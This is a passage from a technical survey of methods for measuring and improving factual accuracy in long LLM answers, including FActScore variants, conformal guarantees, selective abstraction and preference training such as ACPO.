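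Precision does not measure how much an answer leaves out. For example, when asked why English is not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country has no official language, and gave no reason. This answer had 100% precision but 33.7% recall.

Twelve models ranked differently by precision than by recall. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B had nearly the same precision (83.3% and 82.8%), but GPT-4o covered 52% of the listed facts and Qwen covered 44%.

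These recall figures depend heavily on who wrote the list. GPT-4o's recall was 77% on the FactBench prompts, where it had helped to write the lists, and 17% on the Reddit questions. No model got above 18% there, which the team attributes to the variety of human answers. A model also gets no credit for a true and useful claim that isn't on the list. Recall against a list is therefore better for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts than for measuring how complete an answer is.

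### Raising precision without adding information

A model can raise its precision by writing less, by writing what is obvious, or by repeating itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested the last two. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B to write biographies full of uninformative claims or full of repeated ones, and did the same with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The table gives factual precision under FActScore, with and without the filter that they propose, called Core:

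| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 writing trivia scored 28 points higher than Mistral writing real biographies. The team also falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and appended filler sentences. With enough filler, the falsified biographies scored higher than the clean originals under FActScore, but not with Core.

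Core works between extraction and checking. It gives each claim $c_i$ a weight $w_i$ and selects the set of claims with the largest total weight:

$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i, \quad x_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if one of } c_i, c_j \text{ implies the other}.$$

A further condition requires most of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from. The ban on claims that imply each other removes repeats. The weights handle trivia:

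$$w_i = \min_{h}\,-\log P(c_i \mid h),$$

where $h$ runs over a short list of statements that fit almost any subject, such as "she is a person" and "she is famous". A claim that is 99% likely given one of these statements gets a weight of 0.01, and one that is 2% likely gets 3.9. Core drops claims that the list already implies. If a model padded the chemist's biography with four such claims, Core would discard them and return 3/4.

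The filter has drawbacks. It lowered the precision of ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, and its results depend on the small models that judge implication and likelihood. It also doesn't penalise very short answers, so Core still needs to be paired with a measure of recall.

Models not trained to cheat also pad their answers, but more mildly. For methods that write long answers, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that discarding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the fact-seeking instructions, so the irrelevant claims were evidently true more often than the relevant ones. The section on training models to omit weakly supported claims covers ACPO's experiments on answer length.

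### Claims that matter more than others

Equal weights also mean that one crucial error barely changes the score of a long answer. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then make two altered copies of each answer, one without its most important fact and one with that fact falsified. Their VITAL metrics use only the claims that a model labels as vital to the question, rather than okay or less important. Recall uses a list of similarly labelled facts drawn from source documents.

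On questions with a single answer, the results in percent were:

| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore precision | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision of vital claims | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Answers missing any vital fact | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

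Precision can't detect a missing fact, even when it counts only vital claims. The yes-or-no measures react strongly to a false fact, but they also flag 45% of the unaltered answers. On open-ended prompts such as biographies, restricting precision to vital claims helped little: falsifying the key fact lowered it by 7 points, compared with 5 for FActScore. A biography has no obvious key fact, and the model labelled about 11 claims per answer as vital.

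The open-ended answers also give some evidence that errors cluster in particular answers. About 83% of their vital claims were supported. If errors were independent, roughly 88% of answers would contain at least one unsupported vital claim, but only 53% did.

The VITAL metrics select claims and then count them equally. The team also tried weights that fall steadily with a claim's rank, but kept them in an appendix because such weights assume that each claim is strictly more important than the next.

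If a claim has value $v$ when true and incurs a penalty $kv$ when false, $v$ cancels and the threshold is still $k/(1+k)$, however important the claim is. Importance raises the threshold only if it increases the penalty for an error proportionally more than the value of being right. With a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each claim, true or false, the threshold becomes $\lambda/v$, which is lower for important claims. The two rules are therefore equivalent only when all claims have the same value.

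### How to count a hedged claim

Precision has no obvious place for "possibly in 1931". The table scores four versions of the chemist's biography under three conventions and under the payoffs from earlier in this section:

| Version | Hedged claims left out | Hedged claims count as errors | Hedged claims count as stated | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four claims stated | 75% | 75% | 75% | 2.0 |
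| Only the false year hedged | 100% | 75% | 75% | 2.8 |
| Everything but her profession hedged | 100% | 25% | 75% | 1.8 |
| Year hedged, prize omitted | 100% | 67% | 67% | 1.8 |

If factual precision leaves hedged claims out of the denominator, a model can score 100% by stating one safe claim and hedging everything else. If hedged claims count as errors, hedging the false year gains nothing and hedging a true claim loses credit, so a model does best by sounding certain. If they count as stated claims, hedging has no effect on the score, which happens by accident whenever an extractor drops the word "possibly". Only the payoffs rank the second version first, as they should, but they require someone to decide how to score a hedge.

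Tests of short answers have the same difficulty with questions that a model declines. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports accuracy over all questions, for which guessing is the best strategy, and accuracy over attempted questions, which favours declining. It also reports their harmonic mean, F1. With $c$ correct answers to $n$ of $N$ questions, F1 is $2c/(N+n)$, the same form as F1@K, so a guess is expected to raise F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current score.

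Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess correctly on 25% of the other 40. Its F1 is 70% if it guesses and 75% if it declines. But this benchmark's "hedging rate" is the share of questions a model didn't attempt, so F1 doesn't show how much credit a qualified claim deserves.

It is safer to report the number and accuracy of stated and hedged claims separately. Under the payoffs above, a system with calibrated scores hedges only claims with probabilities between 0.29 and 0.62, so between 29% and 62% of its hedged claims should be true. If 95% are true, the system hedges too much. LoGU, a training method covered in the section on training on claims checked against outside sources, uses two accuracy measures instead of one.

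## Removing or rewriting doubtful claims after generation

The most direct way to use claim scores is to edit the finished answer, which leaves the model itself unchanged. An editing system can delete doubtful claims, build a new answer from the best-supported claims in all the samples, or replace a doubtful detail with a broader statement. With a cut-off of 0.5, these edits give the chemist three different biographies:

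| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete claims from the main answer | She was a chemist. She was born in Gothenburg. |
| Build from the claims of all ten samples | She was a chemist. She was born in Gothenburg in 1933. |
| Replace doubtful details with broader ones | She was a chemist. She was born in Gothenburg in the 1930s. |

Five of the ten samples gave 1933, so that year just passes. Eight gave a year in the 1930s, so the decade scores 0.8, although the year in the main answer scored only 0.3. All three edits remove the true claim about the prize. Broader wording would not keep it, because nine samples don't mention any prize.

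### Deleting claims and writing up the rest

Jiang and colleagues call their version of this edit uncertainty-aware decoding. It has three steps:

1. Score every claim in a list of candidates.
2. Drop the claims whose scores fall below a cut-off.
3. Prompt a model to write the remaining claims up as one paragraph.

The prompt tells the model to use all the facts where possible, choose the fullest version of any repeated fact, avoid filler, and let the number of facts determine the length. The cut-off is a percentile of the scores on a small training set. Changing it makes answers either longer and less accurate or shorter and more accurate.

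In tests on GPT-3.5 biographies of 180 people, with five answers for each, the filtered biographies were up to 18% more factual than the model's ordinary answers with the same number of claims. Scoring claims by closeness centrality gave a further gain of 2% to 4% over the best alternative score, and 70% more true claims at a precision of 95%. It also allowed finer control over the cut-off because it produces fewer ties than counting.

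The scoring method gives an answer with no claims a factuality of 1, so a strict cut-off that removes every claim from a biography raises the average. Only the separate count of claims reflects the lost content.

Bouchard and colleagues tested the filter on newer models by dropping the lowest-scoring 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of claims. When they dropped half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. Accuracy rose by varying amounts in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Counting supporting answers usually gave the largest gains, graph scores gave nearly as much, and questioning gave smaller gains.

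The filter raises accuracy but removes more true claims than false ones. Of every 100 original claims, about 72 were true and 28 were false. The 50 that remain include about 45 true claims and 5 false ones, so the filter removes about 27 true claims and 23 false ones. For an average biography of 22 claims, that means losing about six true claims and five false ones. Under the threshold rule from the previous section, the filter is worthwhile only if a false claim does at least 1.2 times as much harm as a true one does good. A milder cut-off would remove fewer true claims but leave more false ones.

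### Building an answer from several samples

Deletion can only shorten the main answer. Atomic Self-Consistency instead uses all the samples to write a new answer. It groups matching claims, drops the small groups, takes one statement from each remaining group, and has a model combine these statements. The new answer can therefore include a well-supported fact that the main answer left out.

Uncertainty-aware decoding can filter either the main answer alone or the same wider pool of claims from several samples. Jiang and colleagues compared the two using the same agreement score. The pool did better when they wanted longer answers, but filtering the main answer alone reached a higher peak accuracy. This is likely because the main answer was their model's low-temperature answer, which contains its most probable statements, while the other samples add many rarer claims.

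A pool can also contain claims that contradict each other. With a cut-off of 0.25, both of the chemist's birth years would pass, since 1931 scores 0.3 and 1933 scores 0.5. The rewriting prompt tells the model to use all the facts but doesn't include instructions for choosing between contradictory ones. A cut-off above 0.5 prevents this if the support checks are accurate, because no sample should support both years, so more than half of the samples can't support each one.

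### Deletion with a guarantee for the whole answer

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the cut-off so that a set share of edited answers contains no false claim. Readers then know how likely an edited answer is to be free of errors, which they can't learn from average accuracy. The method adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set an error rate in advance.

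Suppose that a developer has $n$ answers with a true or false label for every claim, and wants at most a share $\alpha$ of edited answers to contain an error. The procedure is:

1. For each labelled answer $i$, find $r_i$, the highest score that any of its false claims received. If it has no false claims, set $r_i$ to 0.
2. Sort these values from smallest to largest.
3. Set the cut-off $\tau$ to the value in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
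4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above $\tau$.

An edited answer is free of errors exactly when $\tau$ is at least as high as the score of its best-supported false claim. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its own value $r_{\text{new}}$ is equally likely to take any position among the $n+1$ values. Therefore

$$P(r_{\text{new}} \le \tau) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

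With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th value, so at most nine of the labelled answers would keep a false claim. The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, but the system then has to delete more claims.

#### What the guarantee covers

The probability is an average over prompts. Suppose that 80% of prompts are about famous people and 20% are about obscure people. If 97.5% of the edited biographies of famous people are free of errors, but only 60% of those of obscure people are, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.90. The guarantee therefore holds even though 40% of the biographies of obscure people contain a false claim.

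The guarantee also depends on the labels, and it can fail if users ask about different subjects from those in the labelled set. It covers the claims that pass the filter, not errors the model adds while writing them up. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims.

#### Why it can empty the answer

Getting every claim in an answer right is much harder than reaching a high average accuracy, because a single false claim makes the whole answer fail. After the median cut-off, Gemini's biographies kept about 11 claims each, 90% of them true. If errors were independent, only $0.9^{11}$, or 31%, of those biographies would be free of errors. The share would be higher if errors clustered in a few biographies, but making 90% of biographies error-free would still probably require deleting far more than half of the claims.

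False claims that every sample repeats can make a useful answer impossible. Suppose that 1% of claims are false and have the highest possible agreement score. If these claims occur independently, about 22% of answers with 25 claims would contain at least one. For 90% of answers to contain no false claims, the cut-off would have to equal the highest possible score, and no claim could pass.

Mohri and Hashimoto report that, in tests on biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems, they could guarantee 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the model's original output. How much of the output remains depends on how often the model is wrong and how well the scores rank its claims.

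#### Weaker promises that keep more text

In *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) let the guaranteed probability of correctness vary between prompts. Their system can lower this probability when the usual level would remove too much of the answer. They also adjust the scoring function to keep more claims.

Another option is to limit the share of false claims instead of requiring none. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) pool the claims from all labelled answers and find, for each claim, the lowest cut-off at which its edited version is correct. They use a quantile of these cut-offs as the cut-off for new answers. They guarantee that, with high probability, the share of false claims won't exceed the target by more than a small margin.

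They repeated the procedure 500 times on each of two datasets, and the average error rate was close to the target. Individual runs varied, partly because each used only 30% of the prompts for calibration, about 55 biographies or 23 LongFact questions.

### Replacing a detail with a broader one

Goren and colleagues developed that procedure for an edit that they call selective abstraction. Instead of deleting a doubtful claim, the system looks for a less specific version that the model is more confident about:

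1. The model writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. It gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below the cut-off, it writes a series of broader versions, ending with no claim at all. A date might go from 3 March 1920 to March 1920, then to 1920, the 1920s and the 20th century.
4. It rates its confidence in each version, taking the rating of the original claim as a starting point.
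5. The system selects the most specific version above the cut-off.
6. The model writes the selected versions up as a new text.

Each version should follow from the one before it, so it must be at least as likely to be true. The team checked 582 steps by hand and found that 96.2% met this condition. In 2.6%, the model changed a different part of the claim, and in 1.2% the new version didn't follow from the old one.

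The confidence here is the model's own rating. The team excluded scores that require several samples, so the results don't show how well agreement between samples would work instead. Agreement could in principle be used in this procedure, since a broader claim has at least as many supporting samples as a narrower one.

#### Measuring how much information is left

Counting claims can't show what this edit costs, because "born in the 1930s" and "born in 1931" are one claim each. Goren and colleagues instead measure how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. If $E$ is the set of all things of the same kind as the subject, and $E_c$ is the subset that fits the claim, the information in claim $c$ is

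$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log|E_c|}{\log|E|}.$$

The set sizes come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "born in England" scores 0.28, and "is a person" scores 0. Coverage is the total information in the edited text divided by the total in the original.

The measure scores a rare property higher than a common one, whether or not a reader cares about it, and the scores depend on which people Wikidata happens to include.

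#### Results against deletion

The team tested five models on 183 biographies and 76 LongFact questions, and checked claims against Wikipedia. For each method, they plotted the share of false claims against coverage as they varied the cut-off. The table gives the area under that curve, multiplied by 100, over the range of coverage that both methods reached. Lower values are better.

| Model | Biographies, deletion | Biographies, broader claims | LongFact, deletion | LongFact, broader claims |
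|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Replacing doubtful claims with broader ones did better than deleting them in every case. The reduction averaged 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact, and was largest, at 36%, for GPT-5.2's biographies.

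In a simpler method, the model revised each doubtful claim freely, without writing a graded series of versions. This came much closer to the full procedure, which improved on it by 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact but did very slightly worse on gpt-oss-120b's biographies. Much of the benefit over deletion therefore seems to come simply from softening doubtful claims.

Revising the whole answer with one prompt worked less well. At the same coverage, its share of false claims was 11 percentage points higher on biographies and 4 points higher on LongFact. Sampling five answers and asking a model to merge what they shared was worse still, by 16 and 26 points. That baseline relied on the model to identify agreement and didn't count supporting samples, so it is weak evidence about filtering by agreement scores.

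#### When claims become too broad to be useful

In one of the team's examples, gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor, and checking found 70% of its original claims false. A cut-off of 75 reduced this share to 38% and coverage to 68%. A cut-off of 98 reduced the share to 17%, but coverage was only 18%, and the text included the vague statement "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

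Goren and colleagues also had people and models judge whether edited or unedited answers were more useful. The judges generally preferred the edited answers, though how strongly depended on which model had written them. The researchers still warn that making a claim broader doesn't verify it, and they recommend human review and source checks where errors would have serious consequences.

### Choosing the broader claim from the samples

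Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, use the spread of sampled answers to decide how broad a claim should be. Their method works on single questions, so a long answer would first need a question for each claim. Suppose again that ten answers to "In what year was she born?" give 1931 four times, 1933 four times and 1929 twice. The method would handle them as follows:

1. A model groups the answers by meaning, and software counts the answers in each group.
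2. The most frequent answer forms the first set. Here 1931 and 1933 tie, so suppose that it is 1931.
3. A model adds the groups closest in meaning to those already in the set. Adding 1933 gives a set with eight of the ten answers, and adding 1929 gives one with all ten.
4. For each set, a model writes a claim that fits every answer inside the set and none outside it, such as "in the early 1930s" for the second set.
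5. The system uses the claim for the smallest set whose share of the answers reaches a threshold $\lambda$.

A threshold of 0.8 would therefore give "in the early 1930s", and a threshold of 1 would give something like "between 1929 and 1933". Step 3 adds the closest answers first because a set of unrelated answers has no natural description. For example, if the most common answer to when Brexit happened is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if more samples gave 2016.

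The method chooses $\lambda$ using labelled questions and Learn-Then-Test. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above a chosen limit, and it accepts only thresholds for which it can reject that hypothesis. Unlike standard conformal methods, Learn-Then-Test doesn't assume that a higher threshold never increases the error rate. This helps because a model may write a claim for a larger set that isn't broader than the previous claim.

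One of the researchers checked 53 of these claims by listing which sampled answers each claim allowed. Compared with the intended sets, the lists had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.91, so some claims allowed answers they were meant to exclude.

A model with 7 billion parameters was more factual than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, by answering less specifically. This is partly because the scoring doesn't penalise vague answers. In the method's example, the samples name Los Angeles, New York and Chicago as the largest US city, and the method answers "a coastal city", which is true but which few people asking the question would find useful.

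The method also can't broaden a claim that all the samples agree on. If all ten answers gave 1931, the first set would already contain every answer, and the system would state the false year at any threshold. When a model repeats many falsehoods this way, there may be no threshold that meets the chosen error limit.

### Showing the agreement to the reader

An edited answer doesn't show readers which claims were in doubt. Bouchard and colleagues warn that filtering out doubtful claims makes an answer more accurate but also makes it sound more confident, so readers may rely too much on the errors that remain. Their open-source software therefore reports the original answer alongside the edited one, with each claim's score and whether the filter kept it.

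RELIC, an interactive system that Cheng, Zouhar, Arora and colleagues presented in 2024, lets users explore how several long answers from the same model differ in meaning and then correct the text themselves. In a study with ten participants, the team found that it helped people verify generated text, but the sample was too small to estimate how often readers would catch a false claim or wrongly reject a true one.

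Showing readers how much the samples agree can mislead them when the underlying score is misleading. Unlike deletion, though, it keeps true details that few samples mention, such as the chemist's prize, so readers can still look them up.

### Errors in the rewritten text

Deletion and broadening both rely on a model to turn a list of claims into prose, and that model can introduce new errors. In an example from Goren and colleagues, Qwen3 4B's biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey credited him with the Biletnikoff Award, which goes to the best college receiver. A cut-off of 99 removed the claim that he won it but left a description of the award. The rewritten text then added that the award "highlights the level of competition he faced", a link to his career that wasn't in the original answer.

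Once the system had removed the claim that the description depended on, the description had no purpose, and the rewriting model filled the gap. Jiang and colleagues describe this kind of dependence as a limitation of their method.

Rewriting can also lose claims. Jiang and colleagues prompt the model to include all the facts, while Goren and colleagues prompt it to leave out vague or nearly empty statements, so it may drop a claim that was deliberately broadened earlier. Goren and colleagues found that most of the information survived this step. A system could catch many of the remaining errors by splitting the new text into claims and checking each against the selected list, though this would take more model calls.

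### The cost of editing every answer

A deployed system must sample and score answers for each question, then make one more model call to write the final answer. Jiang and colleagues found that their graph-based method gave the best results for a given amount of computation, but their comparison extended to about 20 times the computation needed for a single answer.

Selective abstraction avoids sampling, but it still needs one call each to write, split, rate and reconstruct the answer, and about two more for every doubtful claim. With ten doubtful claims, that is about 24 calls. Goren and colleagues report that their method takes about as long as setting a reasoning model to think for longer, and reduces errors more. The reader has to wait for the whole process to finish, since the system can't display a sentence that it may later delete.

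Training can move much of this computation to before deployment. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme used the output of their pipeline to train a model that rewrites a claim to a requested level of caution without sampling answers each time. Developers can also remove the separate rewriting step by training the original model on edited answers, or on preferences between its own answers, so that it omits or hedges doubtful claims as it writes.

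## Training models to omit weakly supported claims

With preference training, developers can do the sampling and scoring once, before deployment. They sample several answers to each training prompt, score each answer by how much it agrees with the others, and use direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the model prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The trained model then writes one answer as usual.

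### Confidence in the questions behind an answer

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained models this way on biographies and medical answers:

1. They sampled ten answers for each biography prompt and six for each medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 listed the claims in each answer and turned each claim into a question.
3. Llama 1 7B, a small model from 2023, answered each question 20 times, and software grouped the matching answers.
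4. They scored each claim by the sizes of the groups and averaged these scores over the whole answer.
5. For every two answers to the same prompt, they preferred the one with the higher average, and dropped ties.
6. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

If the groups hold shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ of the 20 answers, the claim's score is either the largest share or

$$\sum_i p_i^2,$$

the probability that two answers drawn at random match. In the paper's example, a model that puts 70% on 1955 and 30% on 1953 as the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's birth year gets 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

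This score depends on the question, not on which answer the biography gave. Ten short answers about the chemist's birth year split four, four and two, so that claim scores 0.36 whichever year the biography states. Training on such scores can't teach the model which year is right, but it can teach it to leave the year out. If the chemist's other three claims score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8, including the year lowers the average from 0.87 to 0.74. Like factual precision, the average favours short answers.

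Tian and colleagues compared these agreement labels with checked labels, which FActScore's checker produced by looking up each claim in Wikipedia. The table gives the average numbers of true and false claims per answer, then precision. The agreement rows use the largest share as the score. In the rows without labels, the plain Llama 1 and Llama 2 models had only supervised fine-tuning on the sampled answers.

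| Model | Training labels | Biographies | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | None | 13.5 / 6.5 (70%) | 10.0 / 6.9 (60%) |
| | Agreement | 9.7 / 2.4 (82%) | 11.5 / 5.6 (67%) |
| | Checked | 14.5 / 3.7 (81%) | 12.6 / 4.2 (75%) |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 13.5 / 6.5 (69%) | 10.7 / 6.2 (63%) |
| | Agreement | 11.7 / 3.5 (78%) | 12.9 / 5.3 (71%) |
| | Checked | 19.3 / 2.8 (88%) | 13.3 / 3.0 (81%) |
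| Llama 2 7B Chat | None | 21.4 / 6.3 (77%) | 9.6 / 6.7 (62%) |
| | Agreement | 19.1 / 5.0 (80%) | 12.6 / 7.2 (63%) |
| | Checked | 20.0 / 4.4 (82%) | 11.9 / 6.2 (67%) |

These models are old, but the difference between the two kinds of label is still informative. Training on agreement labels raised precision in all six cases, but on biographies it did so by making the model write less. With agreement labels, Llama 1 lost 3.8 true claims and 4.1 false ones per biography, while checked labels removed 2.8 false claims and added a true one. For the chat model, already trained on human preference ratings, agreement labels removed 2.3 true claims and only 1.3 false ones. Under the threshold rule, that is an improvement only if a false claim does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a true one does good.

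Medical answers contained more true claims after training with either kind of label. Llama 1 supplied the short answers in every experiment, which also complicates the Llama 2 results because the newer models learned from an older model's confidence. Tian and colleagues had people check answers only from the model trained on checked labels, whose biographies rose from 58% to 85% correct in a sample of 25.

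### ACPO

Using GPT-3.5 to extract claims and write questions makes this method expensive. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, estimate that applying it to the LongFact prompts would take 2 million GPT-3.5 calls. They describe a related 2024 method, SKT, that has the same cost in extraction but replaces repeated sampling with self-evaluation, in which the model judges its own claims. Their method, ACPO, uses only the model in training and a small embedding model:

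1. The model writes 30 answers to each prompt.
2. Software splits the answers into sentences, which serve as the claims.
3. Software clusters the sentences that have similar embeddings.
4. Each sentence in a cluster of at least two adds 1 to its answer's score, and each sentence alone in its cluster subtracts 1.
5. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form one training pair for DPO.

Suppose that these are three of the 30 answers about the chemist, and that nearly all the samples give her profession and many give her birthplace:

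| Answer | Sentence scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist. She was born in Gothenburg. | +1, +1 | 2 |
| She was a chemist. She was born in Gothenburg in 1931 and won a minor prize in 1968. | +1, −1 | 0 |
| She was a chemist. She studied in Vienna. She later ran a dye works. | +1, −1, −1 | −1 |

If the other 27 answers score between −1 and 2, the first and third answers form the pair, and the main answer goes unused. The main answer's second sentence loses a point because no other sample combines the same details, even though the birthplace it gives is well supported.

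The threshold is lenient because a sentence needs a match in only one of the other 29 answers. An invented detail that the model writes in 7% of answers will have a match about 88% of the time ($1 - 0.93^{29}$). ACPO therefore mostly penalises details that the model produces only once. Loose clustering can also group sentences that give different birth years, and both would then earn a point.

#### Results

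Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, on 2,097 LongFact prompts. They compared ACPO with FactAlign, a 2024 method that trains on claims checked against Wikipedia. The table gives precision in percent, with the number of claims per answer in brackets:

| Model and test | Untrained | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, biographies | 41.7 (88.4) | 47.1 (100.9) | 51.8 (67.1) |
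| Phi-3, LongFact | 78.0 (90.2) | 81.2 (113.8) | 84.6 (70.7) |
| Llama 3, biographies | 55.9 (61.0) | 57.1 (56.7) | 58.0 (68.0) |
| Llama 3, LongFact | 79.8 (121.2) | 83.3 (119.9) | 82.1 (143.8) |

ACPO beat FactAlign in three of the four settings and by an average of 1.95 points across all four. Part of that margin arose because ACPO's model always chose the most probable next token when writing its test answers, while the others sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.6. When all the models chose the most probable token, ACPO still led in three settings, but the average margin fell to 1.2 points.

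FactAlign may also be easy to beat. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that FactAlign's released model improved on the model it was trained from, but the gain disappeared when the researchers retrained it without part of the original training data. Biographies by Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 34.3% with FactAlign training and 35.1% without it. The study didn't test ACPO or Tian and colleagues' method.

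Multiplying average precision by the average number of claims gives a rough count of the true and false claims each model gained or lost. Phi-3's biographies lost about 2 true claims and 19 false ones, while its LongFact answers lost about 11 true claims and 9 false ones. Llama 3 didn't learn to omit more, and its biographies gained about 5 true claims and 2 false ones.

#### Why one model wrote less and the other more

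If an answer has $n$ sentences and a share $q$ of them have partners, its ACPO score is

$$nq - n(1-q) = n(2q-1).$$

A longer answer therefore scores higher if more than half of its sentences have partners, and lower if fewer do. Based on the cluster counts that Chen and colleagues report, roughly 73% of Llama 3's sentences and 56% of Phi-3's had partners on the training prompts. An average extra sentence added about half a point to Llama 3's score and almost nothing to Phi-3's. Llama 3's preferred answers were accordingly longer than its rejected ones (average length 478 against 457), and Phi-3's were shorter (307 against 327).

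Scoring each supported sentence +1 and each unsupported sentence −1 is equivalent to giving each supported sentence 2 points and subtracting 1 point for every sentence. The subtracted point acts like the penalty per claim in the section on precision and informativeness. Without it, only the number of supported sentences affects the score, so the score favors long answers.

Chen and colleagues tested this and other changes on Phi-3's biographies. The last column is again a rough count:

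| Version | Precision | Claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, most probable tokens | 42.9 | 85.3 | 37 |
| ACPO | 51.8 | 67.1 | 35 |
| No penalty for unsupported sentences | 46.9 | 99.7 | 47 |
| Prefer the longest answer | 41.3 | 97.6 | 40 |
| Prefer the shortest answer | 42.8 | 10.6 | 5 |
| Clusters need three sentences | 50.4 | 48.7 | 25 |
| Pair the five best with the five worst | 49.4 | 64.3 | 32 |

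Preferring the shortest answer removed almost seven-eighths of the claims without raising precision, so ACPO's gain can't come from brevity alone. Requiring more support through the stricter cluster threshold removed about ten more true claims than ACPO did and slightly lowered precision.

The researchers treat the version without a penalty as a failure because its precision is lower. By the counts above, it wrote about 12 more true claims than ACPO and 21 more false ones. It is therefore worse only when a false claim does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a true one does good, which is the case in most uses but not all.

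Another experiment started from the version with five preferred and five rejected answers and replaced one or two of the rejected ones with answers chosen by length, so that training wouldn't reward length or brevity itself. With two replaced, the precision of Llama 3's biographies rose from 57.3% to 59.7%, and the number of claims fell from 83 to 68. For Phi-3, precision rose from 49.4% to 50.6% and the number of claims from 64 to 67. The replacements thus counteracted each model's drift toward longer or shorter answers, though Phi-3 still did better on biographies with plain ACPO.

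#### Training compared with choosing among samples

Researchers can also use the same score without any training, to choose among several generated answers. On biographies, picking the highest-scoring answer from the untrained Phi-3 gave a precision of 45.7%, compared with 51.8% for a single answer from the trained model. Picking the highest-scoring answer from the trained model gave 54.0%. Lowering the untrained model's temperature, a simpler way to make answers more consistent, never raised precision above 43.2%.

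For ACPO, embedding and clustering the sentences took 3.3 seconds per training question, while checking the same sentences with GPT-4 took 922 seconds. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours on four graphics processors.

### What a pair of whole answers can teach

Neither method tells the model which claim made an answer worse. DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers, and the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

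$$\log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t}).$$

Training therefore raises the probability of every token in the preferred answer and lowers the probability of every token in the rejected one, whether the statement is true or false. If the chemist's original biography is the rejected answer, her birthplace and her prize lose probability along with the false year. If the preferred answer also gives the birthplace, the two effects on it partly cancel. The prize appears only in the rejected answer, so the model learns to avoid it as much as the year.

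In one pair from ACPO's training data, both answers describe the De Beers diamond monopoly and correctly state that Cecil Rhodes founded the company in 1888. The rejected answer also invents a rival firm called Cut Stone and a government plan to nationalise the industry, but nothing in the pair marks those sentences as the problem. Over thousands of pairs, though, the model becomes less likely to make the kinds of statement that appear more often in rejected answers. When these include specific details that the model has low confidence in, it learns to leave such details out.

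The model has to learn to omit weakly supported claims as a general habit, because the test questions concern people and topics outside the training set. Tian and colleagues assume that a model has some internal sign of the limits of its knowledge, and that training can connect this sign to what the model writes. A model could also learn something narrower, such as a style that suits biographies.

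In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on about 2,700 pairs of biographies each, using FActScore to choose the better biography in each pair, and then tested the models on other tasks as well. With DPO, Llama 3's precision rose from 86.4% to 91.9% on biographies and from 69.1% to 72.3% on long answers about other topics. But its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 70.2% on short factual questions and from 82.9% to 56.0% on questions with a false premise.

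The researchers attribute this to too little learning. They compared the tokens that Llama 2 ranked highest before and after training, and found less than a third as many changes on other topics as on biographies. But that comparison used only long answers, and Llama 3's 27-point fall on false-premise questions is a large change in behaviour, so too little learning can't be the whole explanation.

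#### Pairs about single claims

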